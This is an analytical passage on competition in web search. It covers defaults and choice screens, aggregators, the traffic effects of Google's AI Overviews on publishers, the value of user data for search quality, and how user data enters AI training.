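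The sample also differs from the public. Participants were 36 years old on average, compared with 48 for American adults, and 58% had a college degree, compared with 33%. All were used to doing small tasks for money. The researchers excluded anyone who used a second browser on the same computer, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who multi-home. It covers only Google and Bing, and the model assumes that neither firm changes its advertising in response to a policy, which is the response that Chen and Schwartz study.

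One of the economists, Matthew Gentzkow, has belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded, in addition to the group's other ties to Microsoft and Google. The economists wrote in ProMarket that Microsoft had no right to review the paper. They filed *Pre-Analysis Plan* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) before recruiting anyone, which limited their freedom to pick convenient comparisons afterwards. The plan covers the experimental results but not the simulated policies.

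### Europe's choice screens

European regulators have tried something close to the active-choice treatment on millions of people. From 2010, Microsoft had to show Windows users a menu of browsers. Vasquez Duque estimates that this cut Internet Explorer's share by about 2 percentage points, though the browser was also losing users in countries without the menu. After a European Commission decision in 2018, Google began showing a menu of search engines on Android devices. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) found that changes to default settings in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) reduced Google's share by less than 1 percentage point.

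The Digital Markets Act, an EU law that places special duties on the largest platforms, extended choice screens to more devices in March 2024. To measure their effect, Vasquez Duque used monthly market shares from other rich countries to estimate what EU shares would have been without the law. Google's actual search share was 0.56 points lower than this estimate, and Chrome's browser share was 1.8 points lower. The experiment and the simulation produced similar estimates for search, 1.2% of Google users and 1.3 points of market share.

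Market-wide figures understate a choice screen's effect on the people who see it, because it appears mainly on new devices. In the UK, Google's voluntary version reaches about 20% of Android devices in use each year. If the EU's choice screen had reached the same fraction of users, a market-wide loss of 0.56 percentage points would mean a loss of nearly 3 points among those who saw it, which is still small. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the loss to the choice screen, since the shift was largest in June, three months after the law took effect. New devices may have taken time to reach buyers, or something else may have caused the shift.

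Russia and Turkey, where Google lost more than 10 points each, suggest that changing a default moves far more people than offering a choice, at least where a strong local rival exists. People sometimes cite both losses as evidence that choice screens work, but Turkey didn't use one. It stopped Google from requiring phone makers to make it the default, and Huawei, a popular brand there, switched to the Russian engine Yandex. Russia did use a choice screen, but it also ended Google's exclusive deals, and the screen's only alternatives were Yandex and Mail.ru, both Russian.

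Better design might make choice screens more effective. Mozilla's *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023) reports that different designs changed people's choices on simulated phones and computers. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and would gain from effective screens. Vasquez Duque replies that people in paid studies pay attention to screens they would click through at home.

The Competition and Markets Authority argues that counting switchers is a misleading test of choice screens, since a person who considers the alternatives and keeps Google has also made a choice. This is a fair point about users' welfare, and the simulated $5.47 gain from active choice supports it. But market share is the better test of whether choice screens weaken Google's dominance, and Google's share has barely changed.

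In January 2026 the authority, citing Allcott and colleagues, proposed adding a "test-drive" to the UK's choice screen, which would let users try another search engine for about two weeks before being asked to choose again. The simulated policy that raised Bing's market share by 15 points put every user on Bing first. The test-drive would reach only users who volunteer, and the people who tried Bing in the experiment were paid to do it.

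## Aggregators: how control of users becomes control of suppliers

Allcott and colleagues estimate that most people would choose Google even if they compared it carefully with Bing, so hotels, shops and newspapers that want to reach them have to deal with Google. *Aggregation Theory* (2015), an essay by the business analyst Ben Thompson in his newsletter, Stratechery, explains how a firm turns such a position into power over suppliers. Thompson refined the idea in *Defining Aggregators* (2017).

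### Why suppliers come

Thompson divides a market into suppliers, distributors and consumers. Before the internet, distribution was expensive, and whoever controlled it had power over suppliers. A newspaper owned the presses and the delivery vans, so it could hire the writers and charge advertisers heavily to reach its readers. Today anyone can publish an article and send it to one more reader for almost nothing. Articles are plentiful and readers need help finding the good ones, so the profits go to the firm they use to find them.

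He defines an aggregator as a firm that has a direct relationship with its users, spends next to nothing to serve one more user, and attracts suppliers because the users are there. Each new supplier makes the firm more useful, so winning further users gets cheaper as it grows. Apple's phone business doesn't qualify, because each phone costs money to make, but its App Store roughly does. Aggregators differ in what they pay for supply. Netflix buys its programmes, and Uber has to check its drivers' backgrounds. Google gets websites for free, and many site owners pay specialists to help them rank higher.

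An aggregator doesn't need the direct network effect that kept Ana on her messaging app. People looking for a plumber go to Google because they expect to find one there, regardless of who else is using it. Where suppliers have to sign up, an indirect network effect also attracts users. But Bing can read the same public web pages as Google, so a rival search engine doesn't have to persuade websites to join. It has to be at least as good at finding things and get people to notice, and defaults and inattention protect Google by making it harder to get noticed.

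The legal scholar Tim Wu regards aggregators as ordinary two-sided markets and ridicules the claim that the internet cut transaction costs to zero. Thompson replies that the internet has had a massive effect on those costs. They disagree mostly about how new aggregators are, and a hotel depends on Google whichever of them is right. Thompson is also wary of breaking aggregators up. He argues that people choose them for good service, that if a court broke one up another would soon replace it, and that they give small businesses a cheap way to reach customers.

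### What a place on the page is worth

Thompson's essays don't measure how much power an aggregator has over suppliers. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured one kind of power, the ability to redirect visitors by changing the order of search results. They built a browser extension and personally recruited 85 people, who used it between September 2023 and January 2024. Each time someone searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds while it picked an arrangement at random. Some arrangements left the page unchanged, while others swapped two of the top three results or removed the advertisements and shopping boxes. The extension recorded where people clicked but not what they had searched for. Of the 45,625 usable clicks, nearly 99% were on Google.

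Google's top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% after swapping places with the second result, a loss of 44% of its visitors. It lost more than half in third place, and the second result lost 39% when it moved down to third. Whichever result came first got the most clicks, but Google's own first choice did better there than the others, so people did not choose by position alone.

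On pages with shopping boxes, the boxes took 22% of clicks, mostly from ordinary results, and advertisements took close to 30%. The top result on these pages lost 66% of its clicks when it was moved down one place and the boxes and advertisements were added. These pages made up only 3.2% of the data.

The participants were the researchers' own contacts, so they may not resemble the public. However, the European Commission had earlier reported a loss of similar size in the UK for a result that fell two places. The experiment also predates the spread of AI answers, which Google made a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024.

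Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measured performative power, which is how far a platform can change what people do by changing its algorithm. Measuring it doesn't require defining a market, the step on which the FTC's case against Meta failed. But performative power isn't the same as market power. A newspaper editor also redirects readers when she moves a story from the front page to page 12, and she loses them if she does it badly too often. Google's power over suppliers likewise lasts only as long as users tolerate the results. The extension made small changes and there was no sign that anyone noticed, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much users would tolerate.

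Small changes in ranking can still be worth a lot of money. Suppose 1,000 people a month search for hotels in one town and each clicks once. At the click rates in the experiment, first place brings a hotel 430 visitors and second place 240. If a visitor is worth €2, the hotel in second place would pay up to €380 a month for an advertisement that won back the other 190. Its rivals bid for the same reason, which pushes the price up. Google runs the auction and decides how far down the page the free results begin, so it earns more by pushing them lower, up to the point where users start to leave.

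### Favouring its own services

Google faces a similar temptation when it ranks businesses that compete with its own. In 2017 the European Commission fined it €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites while showing its own in eye-catching boxes. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

The Digital Markets Act now forbids such favouritism by the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking that rule in search (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). It fined Google another €430 million for stopping developers on Google Play, the Android app store, from freely telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. This is an example of an aggregator setting terms for its suppliers.

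The search decision covers nine Google services, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, including flights, hotels, maps, sports results and a solitaire game that appears when someone searches for one. The Commission asked whether Google offers a service distinct from search, whether others offer something similar, and whether Google gives its own more prominence. Rivals could sometimes get equal prominence by becoming Google's partners, but the Commission held that this turned them into suppliers to Google's service. Shops, for instance, can't bid directly for a place among the product advertisements. They have to go through a comparison-shopping service, and Google's own service competes in the same auctions.

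Google argued that search results can take any form, including direct answers, so its flight and hotel boxes are just search results. The Commission instead treated a box as a separate service if it let people filter and compare offers with a view to buying.

The law doesn't require the Commission to show that anyone was harmed, so the decision is evidence of favouritism but not of loss to users. The fine was about 0.13% of Alphabet's yearly turnover, against a legal maximum of 10%. Google had 60 days to comply. It has proposed and begun testing changes that the Commission describes as substantial progress.

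The decision doesn't cover AI answers, although the Commission is discussing with Google how the decision's principles might apply to them. Google may have a better defence for AI answers because it builds them from pages in its search index. By contrast, it licenses most of the data in its sports box from selected companies, which helped persuade the Commission that the box was not search.

### When the page answers the question

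Search results show a little of a website's text to help people decide whether to visit. An AI answer uses the text to give readers what they were looking for, so they may have no reason to visit the site. Google's AI Overviews are short summaries, with links to their sources, that usually sit above the ordinary results. In AI Mode, people converse with Google's Gemini model instead. According to figures from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, cited in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026), Overviews appeared on 43% of US searches by mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

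The best evidence on lost visits comes from a randomised experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific in January 2026 and had them use a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. A second group saw Google as usual, and a third group's searches went to AI Mode.

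On searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people from whom it was hidden. The Overview therefore reduced clicks to outside websites on these searches by 38%. On searches without one, the two groups clicked about equally, as expected if they were otherwise alike. Overviews that appeared lower on the page had no effect. Agarwal and Sen later revised the loss to 39.8%, and Liu cites a second randomised experiment that also found about 40%.

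The loss is smaller across all searches, because most of them had no Overview:

| Version of Google | Clicks to outside websites per search | Searches with no such click |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews removed | 0.64 | 50% |
| Ordinary Google | 0.52 | 60% |
| AI Mode | 0.36 | 70% |

Overviews thus reduced these users' total clicks to websites by about 19%, and the reduction will grow if Google shows Overviews more often. The AI Mode row is less reliable because many people in that group removed the extension or installed another one to get around it, and those who stayed probably minded AI Mode least.

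Clicks on advertisements stayed at about 0.02 per search with or without an Overview, although a modest change could go undetected with so few clicks. The results suggest that businesses that rely on free results lost many visitors, while those that pay Google did not.

In a survey after two weeks, people were as satisfied with Google without Overviews as with them. This suggests that the benefit of Overviews is too small for people to notice its absence. Radsch (2026), who directs a media programme at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, argues in *No Cure Without Evidence* that this means Overviews give users nothing. That reading is too strong, since the survey could easily have missed a few seconds saved on each search.

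The effect has the same direction in other measurements, but its size varies. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked 900 American adults during March 2025. Participants clicked a result on 8% of pages with an Overview and 15% of pages without one, and clicked a source cited in the Overview on only 1%. People who type long questions may click less anyway, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the length and form of the query. The researchers reconstructed the pages in April, so some may have changed since the searches.

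*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compared visits from search engines to the English versions of about half a million Wikipedia articles with visits to the German and French versions, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet made AI Overviews standard. After May 2024, English visits fell by about 5% relative to the others, or roughly 100 million a month. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if the whole loss occurred there, it would amount to 12% to 14% of American visits. Other changes that affected English readers more could have contributed to the decline. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google disputes the study's measure of visits.

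Publishers' own figures vary much more. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told the UK's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is a worst case from a company seeking regulation. A survey of premium publishers described in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found a median year-on-year fall of 10% in visits from Google over eight weeks in mid-2025.

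Some suppliers gain from AI search. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares Reddit's adult communities, which Google's AI Overviews do not cite, with its other communities. The communities that Overviews could cite gained comments and commenters relative to the adult ones. Reddit rarely ranks at the top of ordinary search results but is among the most cited sources in Overviews, so it had little to lose from them, and they gave users a new way to find it.

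AI assistants from other companies send even fewer people to websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions lead to a website visit, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session can contain several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider. Publishers would therefore lose readers to AI answers even if Google had many strong competitors, but Google's dominance affects whether they can refuse to supply their text or charge for it.

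### Google's reply

Google rejects the idea that AI answers take visitors from websites. When the Pew Research Center first published its March 2025 tracking study, a Google spokesperson dismissed its "flawed methodology and skewed queryset" and said that AI features lead people to ask more questions, which creates new chances to reach websites (*Google’s AI Overviews are hurting clicks*, 2025). Agarwal and Sen tested the claim that people ask more questions and found that they searched about as often with Overviews as without. Google also tells website owners that visitors from its AI features may be more engaged, but in the same experiment, people who clicked through stayed about as long on the websites whether or not they had seen Overviews.

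Google now argues that half of the sites appearing daily in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked the new figures for several websites and found that most did not fit this pattern, though he warns that his sample is not representative. Even if Google is right, its comparison does not answer the main question of how many people would have visited these sites without the AI summaries.

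Advocates also cite a doubtful number. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) says, without giving a source, that roughly 75% of AI Mode searches "reportedly" send nobody elsewhere. The figure probably comes from a usability study in the newsletter Growth Memo, in which people stayed inside AI Mode in about three-quarters of sessions. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, 37 participants worked through seven set tasks in 250 recorded sessions. The study can't support a claim about all AI Mode searches, and the result depends heavily on the task. In tests reported in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode sends traffic on 69% of transactional queries*, people looking for services such as a dermatologist usually did visit a website.

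The 75% figure is nevertheless close to the 70% that Agarwal and Sen measured on a much larger number of ordinary searches. The 75% figure is misleading mainly because it has no baseline. In their experiment, half of all searches ended without a visit to an outside website even with the Overviews removed.

### Why publishers don't leave

A website can tell an automated reader, or crawler, to stay away by adding a line to a file called robots.txt. Publishers that don't want OpenAI to train on their articles can block its crawler without affecting their Google search listings. They can also refuse to let Google train Gemini on their pages. But Google builds AI Overviews from its ordinary search index, so until 2026 a site could stay out of them only by leaving search or giving up the text that describes it in the results. In a 2019 Google experiment, similarly bare listings cut traffic to news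 publishers by 45%.

Google supplied search traffic, which websites can't do without, on condition that they also let it use their text for AI. Economists call this a tie. Rival AI firms have no comparable search traffic to offer, so they may have to pay for text that Google gets free.

In June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI answers without a penalty in search. Google made a setting for this available to all websites worldwide on 31 August. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, sites that use it receive no visitors from AI features, and their ordinary ranking is unaffected.

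Almost nobody has used it. Liu examined 14,871 sites that had already blocked AI crawlers and so seemed the most likely to leave. A week after the change, Overviews still cited more than 99.5% of them. By mid-November, the share of sites that Overviews never cited had not risen among large or small sites. Blocking a crawler is an imperfect sign of wanting to leave, since nearly two-thirds of the sites that refused Gemini training used a one-click option from the internet company Cloudflare. But publishers and news sites that had written the block by hand also stayed.

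One reason is that a site that leaves loses visitors. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) reports that a site that tried leaving estimated that AI features had been sending it 21% of its clicks from Google. Another is that a site gains nothing by leaving on its own. Suppose ten recipe sites each got 100 visits a month from certain searches before Overviews and now get 60, including 5 from links inside the summary. A site that leaves drops to 55, because Google can still summarise the other nine. If all ten left, Google would have nothing to summarise and each site would get its 100 visits back. Ana and her friends had the same problem with their messaging app, but thousands of competing websites can't solve it by talking to each other.

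The right to leave may still help publishers that are hard to replace, because Google now has a reason to pay them to stay. Liu cites press reports that Google pays about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer. The UK authority also requires Google, by March 2027, to let sites withhold individual pages, which publishers may prefer to withdrawing a whole site or section.

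The European Commission has been investigating since December 2025 whether Google used publishers' content for AI Overviews without letting them refuse, and competition authorities in Brazil and India are also examining the effect on publishers. In the United States, the homework-help company Chegg and the magazine publisher Penske Media sued Google in 2025. A federal court dismissed both suits in 2026, and the companies have appealed. Judge Amit Mehta, who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised search, declined in September 2025 to require Google to let publishers opt out of its AI products because he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". Agarwal and Sen's experiment now provides evidence of lost traffic. But Liu's results make it harder to argue that the tie kept most websites in Overviews, so publishers may have a stronger case for payment than for the right to opt out.

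## How much more user data improves a product

The search engine that most people use also collects most of the data on what searchers do. Judge Mehta's 2025 remedies ruling in the Google search case describes Navboost, a ranking system built on counts of how users responded to each page. Google trains it on 13 months of users' searches and clicks. Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much, according to passages of the ruling quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs*. Google therefore gathers data about sixteen times as fast as Bing. Whether that entrenches Google depends on how much the extra data improves its search results.

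### A logarithmic curve

Suppose the quality of a search engine follows

quality = a + c × ln(N)

Here N is the number of searches the engine has recorded, a is its quality after one search, and c sets how much data matters. The natural logarithm of N, ln N, rises by about 0.69 whenever N doubles, so each doubling of the data adds the same amount to quality, whether the engine goes from one thousand searches to two thousand or from one billion to two billion. A rival with one sixteenth of the leader's data is four doublings behind.

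If c is 1.44, each doubling of searches adds 1 point of quality. A leader with 16 million searches is then 4 points ahead of a rival with 1 million. Another million searches would add 1 point to the rival's quality and only 0.09 to the leader's. Google cites these diminishing returns as a reason why its scale matters little. But if both firms grew a hundredfold, the leader would still be 4 points ahead.

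If quality instead stopped improving at 1 million searches, the two engines would be equally good and the rival would need no more data. So it matters whether there is a ceiling that a rival can reach and, if there isn't, how much doubling the data improves quality and whether users notice.

### What Bing's logs show

Allcott and colleagues used Bing's records to estimate how search quality changes with the amount of user data. They measured quality by the click-through rate, here the share of searches in which the user clicks the top result. They drew 43,991 search terms that had no record on Bing in the year to January 2022, and followed each one for the next year as searches for it accumulated. This avoids comparing popular queries with rare ones, which would be misleading because people who type "facebook.com" are easy to satisfy however little data an engine has. *Scale Effects in Web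 Search* (He, Kannan and colleagues, 2017) had also studied new queries, using logs from two large search engines.

The people who make a given search, and what they want from it, can change over time. Someone who searches for a news event on the first day wants to read about it, while someone who searches a week later may only be checking the date. To remove this effect, Allcott and colleagues used only the changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different page on top. This works if extra data can raise clicks only by changing which results Bing shows and in what order.

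The click-through rate rose almost exactly in line with the logarithm of the number of searches. Between 300 and 1,900 searches, the curve rises by 1.5 percentage points, or a little over half a point per doubling, while He et al. had found a rise of about 2 points. Between one search and 5,000, the curve rises by 6.1 points, while Schäfer and Sapi, in *Complementarities in learning from data*, found a rise of 3 to 5 points on Yahoo. Estimates from different engines agree fairly well.

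With Google's data, Bing's click-through rate is predicted to rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, which means that about one more search in 77 would end in a click on the top result. If each doubling of data adds half a point, closing the sixteenfold gap described in the court's ruling would add about 2 points, which is still small.

The effect on market shares is even smaller. When the economists simulated giving Google's data to Bing, Google's share stayed at 88.9% and each user gained one cent a year. Most Google users would never find out that Bing had improved. Even in a simulation without frictions, sharing the data cut Google's share only from 75.7% to 75.6%. The economists could not precisely measure how much users respond to better results, but data sharing still had a minor effect when they assumed the strongest response consistent with their experiment.

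The curve is less certain for popular queries, since few new queries become popular within a year. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of quality, because a person who finds the answer on the results page has no reason to click.

### Rare queries

Over 12 months, more than 38.7% of Bing searches were for queries entered fewer than 100 times, which gives a search engine little data to learn from. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, tested how more data would affect the results for such queries. In April 2020 they persuaded Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, to answer the same 5,000 queries with 12 different amounts of its own click data, from all of it down to 0.1%. Cliqz did not change its algorithm or its index, the stored copy of the web that it searches. More than 560 paid assessors then rated the results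 from Cliqz, Google and Bing for 493 of the queries, without knowing which engine had produced them.

For popular queries, Cliqz reached its best quality with about 20% of its data, and the assessors liked its results about as much as Google's. For rare queries, its results were much worse and were still improving when it used all its data. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones.

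Klein and colleagues estimated that rare queries make up 74% of traffic, which probably overstates the problem for a larger engine. They counted one week of searches by German users of Cliqz's browser software, and a query these users typed once that week may be common on Bing. The experiment also can't show whether Google's data would have closed the gap, because Cliqz had only its own data. Soon afterwards, Cliqz announced that it was shutting down. Jens Prüfer, one of the four economists, had proposed in 2012 that search engines should have to share such data, so the findings support a policy he already favoured.

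### Taking a leader's help away

*Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2024) reports a field experiment in China that tested what happens when a smaller firm loses access to a leader's data. The firm, a technology company, has an app that suggests ways to complete a query as people type, a feature about 100 million people used each month. Some of the suggestions came from the autocomplete service of the country's leading search engine, and the company ranked them together with its own. The experiment covered more than 2.3 million users over 108 days. For a randomly chosen group, the company removed the search engine's suggestions and ranked only its own, using the same algorithm.

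The click-through rate on suggestions was 4.6% lower in the group without the leader's suggestions than in the others. The drop was 8% to 9% in the first three weeks but only about 4% in the last few, and it was smaller for queries on which the company had gathered more data of its own. Lei and colleagues also estimate that a 10% fall in clicks on suggestions reduces clicks on the top search result by 1.85%. The average drop of 4.6% would therefore reduce clicks on the top result by less than 1%.

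The leader's suggestions reflect its algorithm as well as its data, so the data alone may be less valuable. The recovery is more informative. The company had gathered less data of its own while it relied on the leader, and it made up about half of the initial loss within four months. Cliqz had far fewer users and could not have caught up as quickly.

### How the findings fit together

Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing data is necessary for competition in search, while Allcott and colleagues find that it would hardly change anything. Much of the difference comes from the size of the rival each considers. Bing is about four doublings of data behind Google, and the start-up Cliqz was many more behind. A start-up may be unable to offer an acceptable search engine without more data on rare queries, whereas Bing already has enough data that its main difficulty is getting people to try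 it.

The ceiling that Klein and colleagues found for popular queries may also be slow improvement. Going from 20% of the data to all of it is 2.3 doublings, which corresponds to a little over 1 percentage point of clicks on the Bing curve. Assessors who rated about 200 popular queries on a seven-point scale could easily have missed a difference that small.

Klein and colleagues also point out that Microsoft built ChatGPT into Bing in February 2023, yet Google's share had barely changed by September 2024. They treat this as a test of whether a better algorithm can make up for less data. It is a weak test, because most Google users would not have noticed an improvement in Bing, whatever its cause.

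The number of searches a firm handles may understate its advantage if it also knows who is searching. Schäfer and Sapi found that Yahoo's search engine learned faster from the same number of searches when it had more data about each user. Suppose someone searches for "jaguar" after a week of reading car reviews. Her click shows which page suits car buyers, while the engine learns much less from the same click by a stranger. However, a long history of each user may add little. Lei and colleagues cite research by Lesley Chiou and Catherine Tucker, who found that click-through rates did not change when firms such as Yahoo and Microsoft cut the time they kept individual records to 90 days.

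### Learning across users and learning about one user

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) model how data affects competition and distinguish two ways in which a product learns. Google Maps learns across users, since each driver's journey improves the traffic forecast for everyone. Google's Nest thermostat learns about one household, which doesn't improve the product for other households.

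Learning across users acts like a network effect, but it differs from the one in Ana's messaging app in two ways. When her friends leave the app, she loses the value of having them there, but a search engine keeps the clicks of people who stop using it. She also doesn't usually have to guess which search engine others will choose, because she can use whichever is best today and switch tomorrow. For these reasons, among others, data network effects are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock people in, as Hagiu and Wright argue in *Data-enabled learning*.

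Learning about one user acts like a switching cost that grows with use. Suppose a new thermostat is worth 5 to Ana, and after a year of learning her habits it is worth 8. A rival's thermostat that is equally good when new would be worth only 5 to her at first, so she stays even if the rival's is free.

When a product learns in both ways, users again have to guess what others will do. Ana knows that leaving will become harder, so she wants to start with the product that most other people will choose, because it will improve the most. Hagiu and Wright think that Google benefits from this in search, even though users can freely switch to Bing, but the evidence is thin. Klein and colleagues cite a 2019 study of German searches which found that Google often adapted results to the user's region but rarely to the person. An AI assistant that remembers its user would be a better example of a product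 that learns in both ways.

In the model, two firms compete on price over many periods. Customers value each firm's product at a basic amount plus a bonus that rises, up to a ceiling, with the number of customers the firm has served. When learning is only across users, the firm that wins one period wins all the later ones. That firm is also the best one for society, unless customers have to guess what others will do and their guesses favour the other firm. A monopoly is therefore not necessarily harmful just because it grew out of a data feedback loop.

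An entrant with less data can still win if it will eventually get more value from data than the incumbent, because it can charge very little while it learns. This is harder in search, where the price is already zero and a rival would have to pay people to use its service. The reassuring result about social welfare may therefore apply less well to free services.

Forcing the leader to share its data generally helps customers by making the weaker firm a stronger competitor. But if firms expect the policy, they have less reason to win customers with low prices, and customers could be worse off.

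### How data can tip a market

Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021), in *Competing with Big Data*, are more pessimistic. In their model, two firms take turns to improve a free product, and each earns revenue in proportion to its share of users. Improving quality by x costs a firm

γx²/2 + αx(1 − D)

where D is its share of users in the previous period, γ measures how hard it is to innovate, and α measures how much user data helps. A firm with every user pays nothing for the second term, and a firm with none pays it in full.

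In this example, γ is 1, α is 0.4, and each firm considers only its revenue this turn. One extra unit of quality wins half of the market, so a firm improves its product by x = 0.5 − 0.4 × (1 − D). A leader with 75% of users improves by 0.4, which raises its share by 20 points to 95%. The follower, with 5%, improves by only 0.12 and wins back 6 points. On its next turn, the leader takes every user. From then on, the follower wins 5% of users on each of its turns, and the leader takes them back on the next.

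If both firms could use all the data, the second term would vanish. Each would improve by 0.5 on its turn whatever its share, and the leader's advantage would stop growing.

Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that almost any initial difference in quality tips the market if the firms compete for long enough. If the firms care enough about future profits, the leader usually drives the follower out and then stops improving because it has no rival. They regard this lost innovation as the main harm. Sharing data prevents it, but the benefit to society is uncertain because two firms then pay for similar research.

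The result requires that the leader keeps its data to itself and that quality has no ceiling. If there were a ceiling, the follower could catch up once the leader reached it. The logarithmic curve from Bing's logs has no ceiling within the observed range, which supports Prüfer and Schottmüller, although each step up the curve improves quality only slightly.

Their model fits the evidence on users less well. In the model, a modest lead in quality wins every user, but when Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results in an experiment, Bing's use fell by only a few points. Google also hasn't stopped improving. A document published by the U.S. Department of Justice describes Google as rethinking its search system "from the ground-up", with large language models in a bigger role. ChatGPT may now be the competitor Google has to beat.

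An entrant that is no better at innovating than the incumbent needs more than half the market right after launch, or it loses everything. One with much better technology can succeed with less. Google beat Yahoo, which sorted websites by hand, by using an algorithm that ranked pages by the links between them. Google began using records of clicks only in 2001.

The model also applies to link 5, the spread of a platform into new markets. Two markets are connected if user data from one makes it cheaper to improve a product in the other. For example, a search engine could use data on which restaurants people look up to improve a booking service. A firm that is dominant enough in its home market will enter the connected one unless entry is too expensive. If the incumbent there can't learn from its users and the newcomer gains ground right after entering, the newcomer eventually takes over. It can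 then repeat the process elsewhere, which Prüfer and Schottmüller call a domino effect. *The Strategic Value of Data Sharing in Interdependent Markets* predicts that firms with general-purpose AI will offer products in healthcare, finance and transport to gain data.

Prüfer and Schottmüller get this result by assuming that the data carries over. They don't measure how useful search data is in any other market. A traditional firm can also keep the newcomer out by improving its own product first, so that matching it costs too much.

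### What the estimates leave out

The estimates from Bing and Cliqz measure how user data helps an engine choose which links to show for a query, but they leave out the size of the index. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, points out that no search engine can operate without an index. Klein and colleagues see building one mainly as a matter of money, but Mehta's ruling notes that user data also helps an engine decide which sites to visit and how to expand its index. An engine with few users may therefore never store the page that would have answered a rare query. Neither study could detect this, because Cliqz kept its index fixed and Allcott and colleagues measured only changes in Bing's rankings.

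Fresh data matters too. The curve doesn't account for how long the searches took to arrive. Suppose an earthquake brings Google 1,600 searches in the first hour and a rival 100. At that rate, the rival needs 16 hours to collect as many, and by then people may be asking about aftershocks. Bing could not match Google by saving its data for 17 years, because most of it would be out of date, and Bing keeps its search records for only 24 months.

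The same records also have uses besides ranking links. Google's Glue system uses clicks, hovers and other actions across the whole results page, and Mehta called this kind of data "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage". According to the Department of Justice document, it is difficult to quantify how many of Google's ranking signals depend on user data. Nobody has added up the benefits across these uses, but if an engine uses one record for ranking, suggestions, indexing and page design, the total could be much larger than 1.3 percentage points of clicks.

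AI could make additional user data more or less valuable. A language model may understand an unusual query that no one has typed before, which would make user data less valuable for rare queries, where Klein and colleagues found it most useful. Their experiment took place in 2020, and the Bing records end in January 2023, so neither can settle this. The experiment by Agarwal and Sen suggests that AI answers also leave fewer clicks to learn from. On the other hand, people who talk to an assistant may explain what they want, reject a bad answer and ask again, which provides information that click records mostly lack.

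## How user data enters AI systems

Clicks are one of several records of a person's behaviour that can end up in an AI system. Suppose Ana's dishwasher leaks. She once explained on a public forum how she fixed an earlier leak. Now she asks an AI assistant for help, gives its first answer a thumbs-down, then searches the web and clicks on a repair guide. The receipt with the dishwasher's model number is in her email.

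A developer can use the forum post in pretraining and the rated conversation in post-training. A search engine can use the click to choose better pages, including those an assistant bases its answers on. An assistant can read the receipt before replying to Ana, which helps only her. Different firms hold these four records, and a rival can replace some of them far more easily than others.

### Posts and videos in pretraining

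Ana's forum post might teach a model a little about how people describe leaks and what a door seal does, but thousands of other pages teach the same things. The forum's owner holds the post, but anyone can read it, and any crawler can copy it unless the owner blocks crawlers.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, examined 28 privacy policies and related documents from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five acknowledged training on public web data, and Amazon's privacy policy did not mention AI training. OpenAI said it excludes paywalled pages.

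A platform can add material from its own services to its AI training data. Meta told its users that it trains on their posts, photos and captions but not on their private messages. It also said that their videos can help its products recognise trees or a dog chasing a ball. Microsoft listed Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with advertisements as sources. In 2024 X, formerly Twitter, began training its assistant, Grok, on users' public posts unless they turned off a setting.

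Rivals can buy some of the data they lack. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all said they license data from other firms, and Google has reportedly paid for Reddit's forum posts. But King and colleagues note that developers admit they have already collected as much English text from the web as they could, and that more websites now block crawlers. A newcomer therefore has a harder time gathering text than a firm that copied the web five years ago, even if neither owns a platform.

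Owning a platform probably helps most with video. A crawler can copy a text forum quickly, but copying a large share of YouTube would take enormous bandwidth, and Google could easily notice and stop it. It is less clear how much an assistant that works mainly in text gains from video.

### Meta's European posts

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a legal ground for using personal data. Meta relied on "legitimate interest", which lets a firm use the data without consent if its need for the data outweighs the rights of the people concerned. In spring 2025, Meta told Europeans that from 27 May it would train its AI on adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram, and gave them a form to object.

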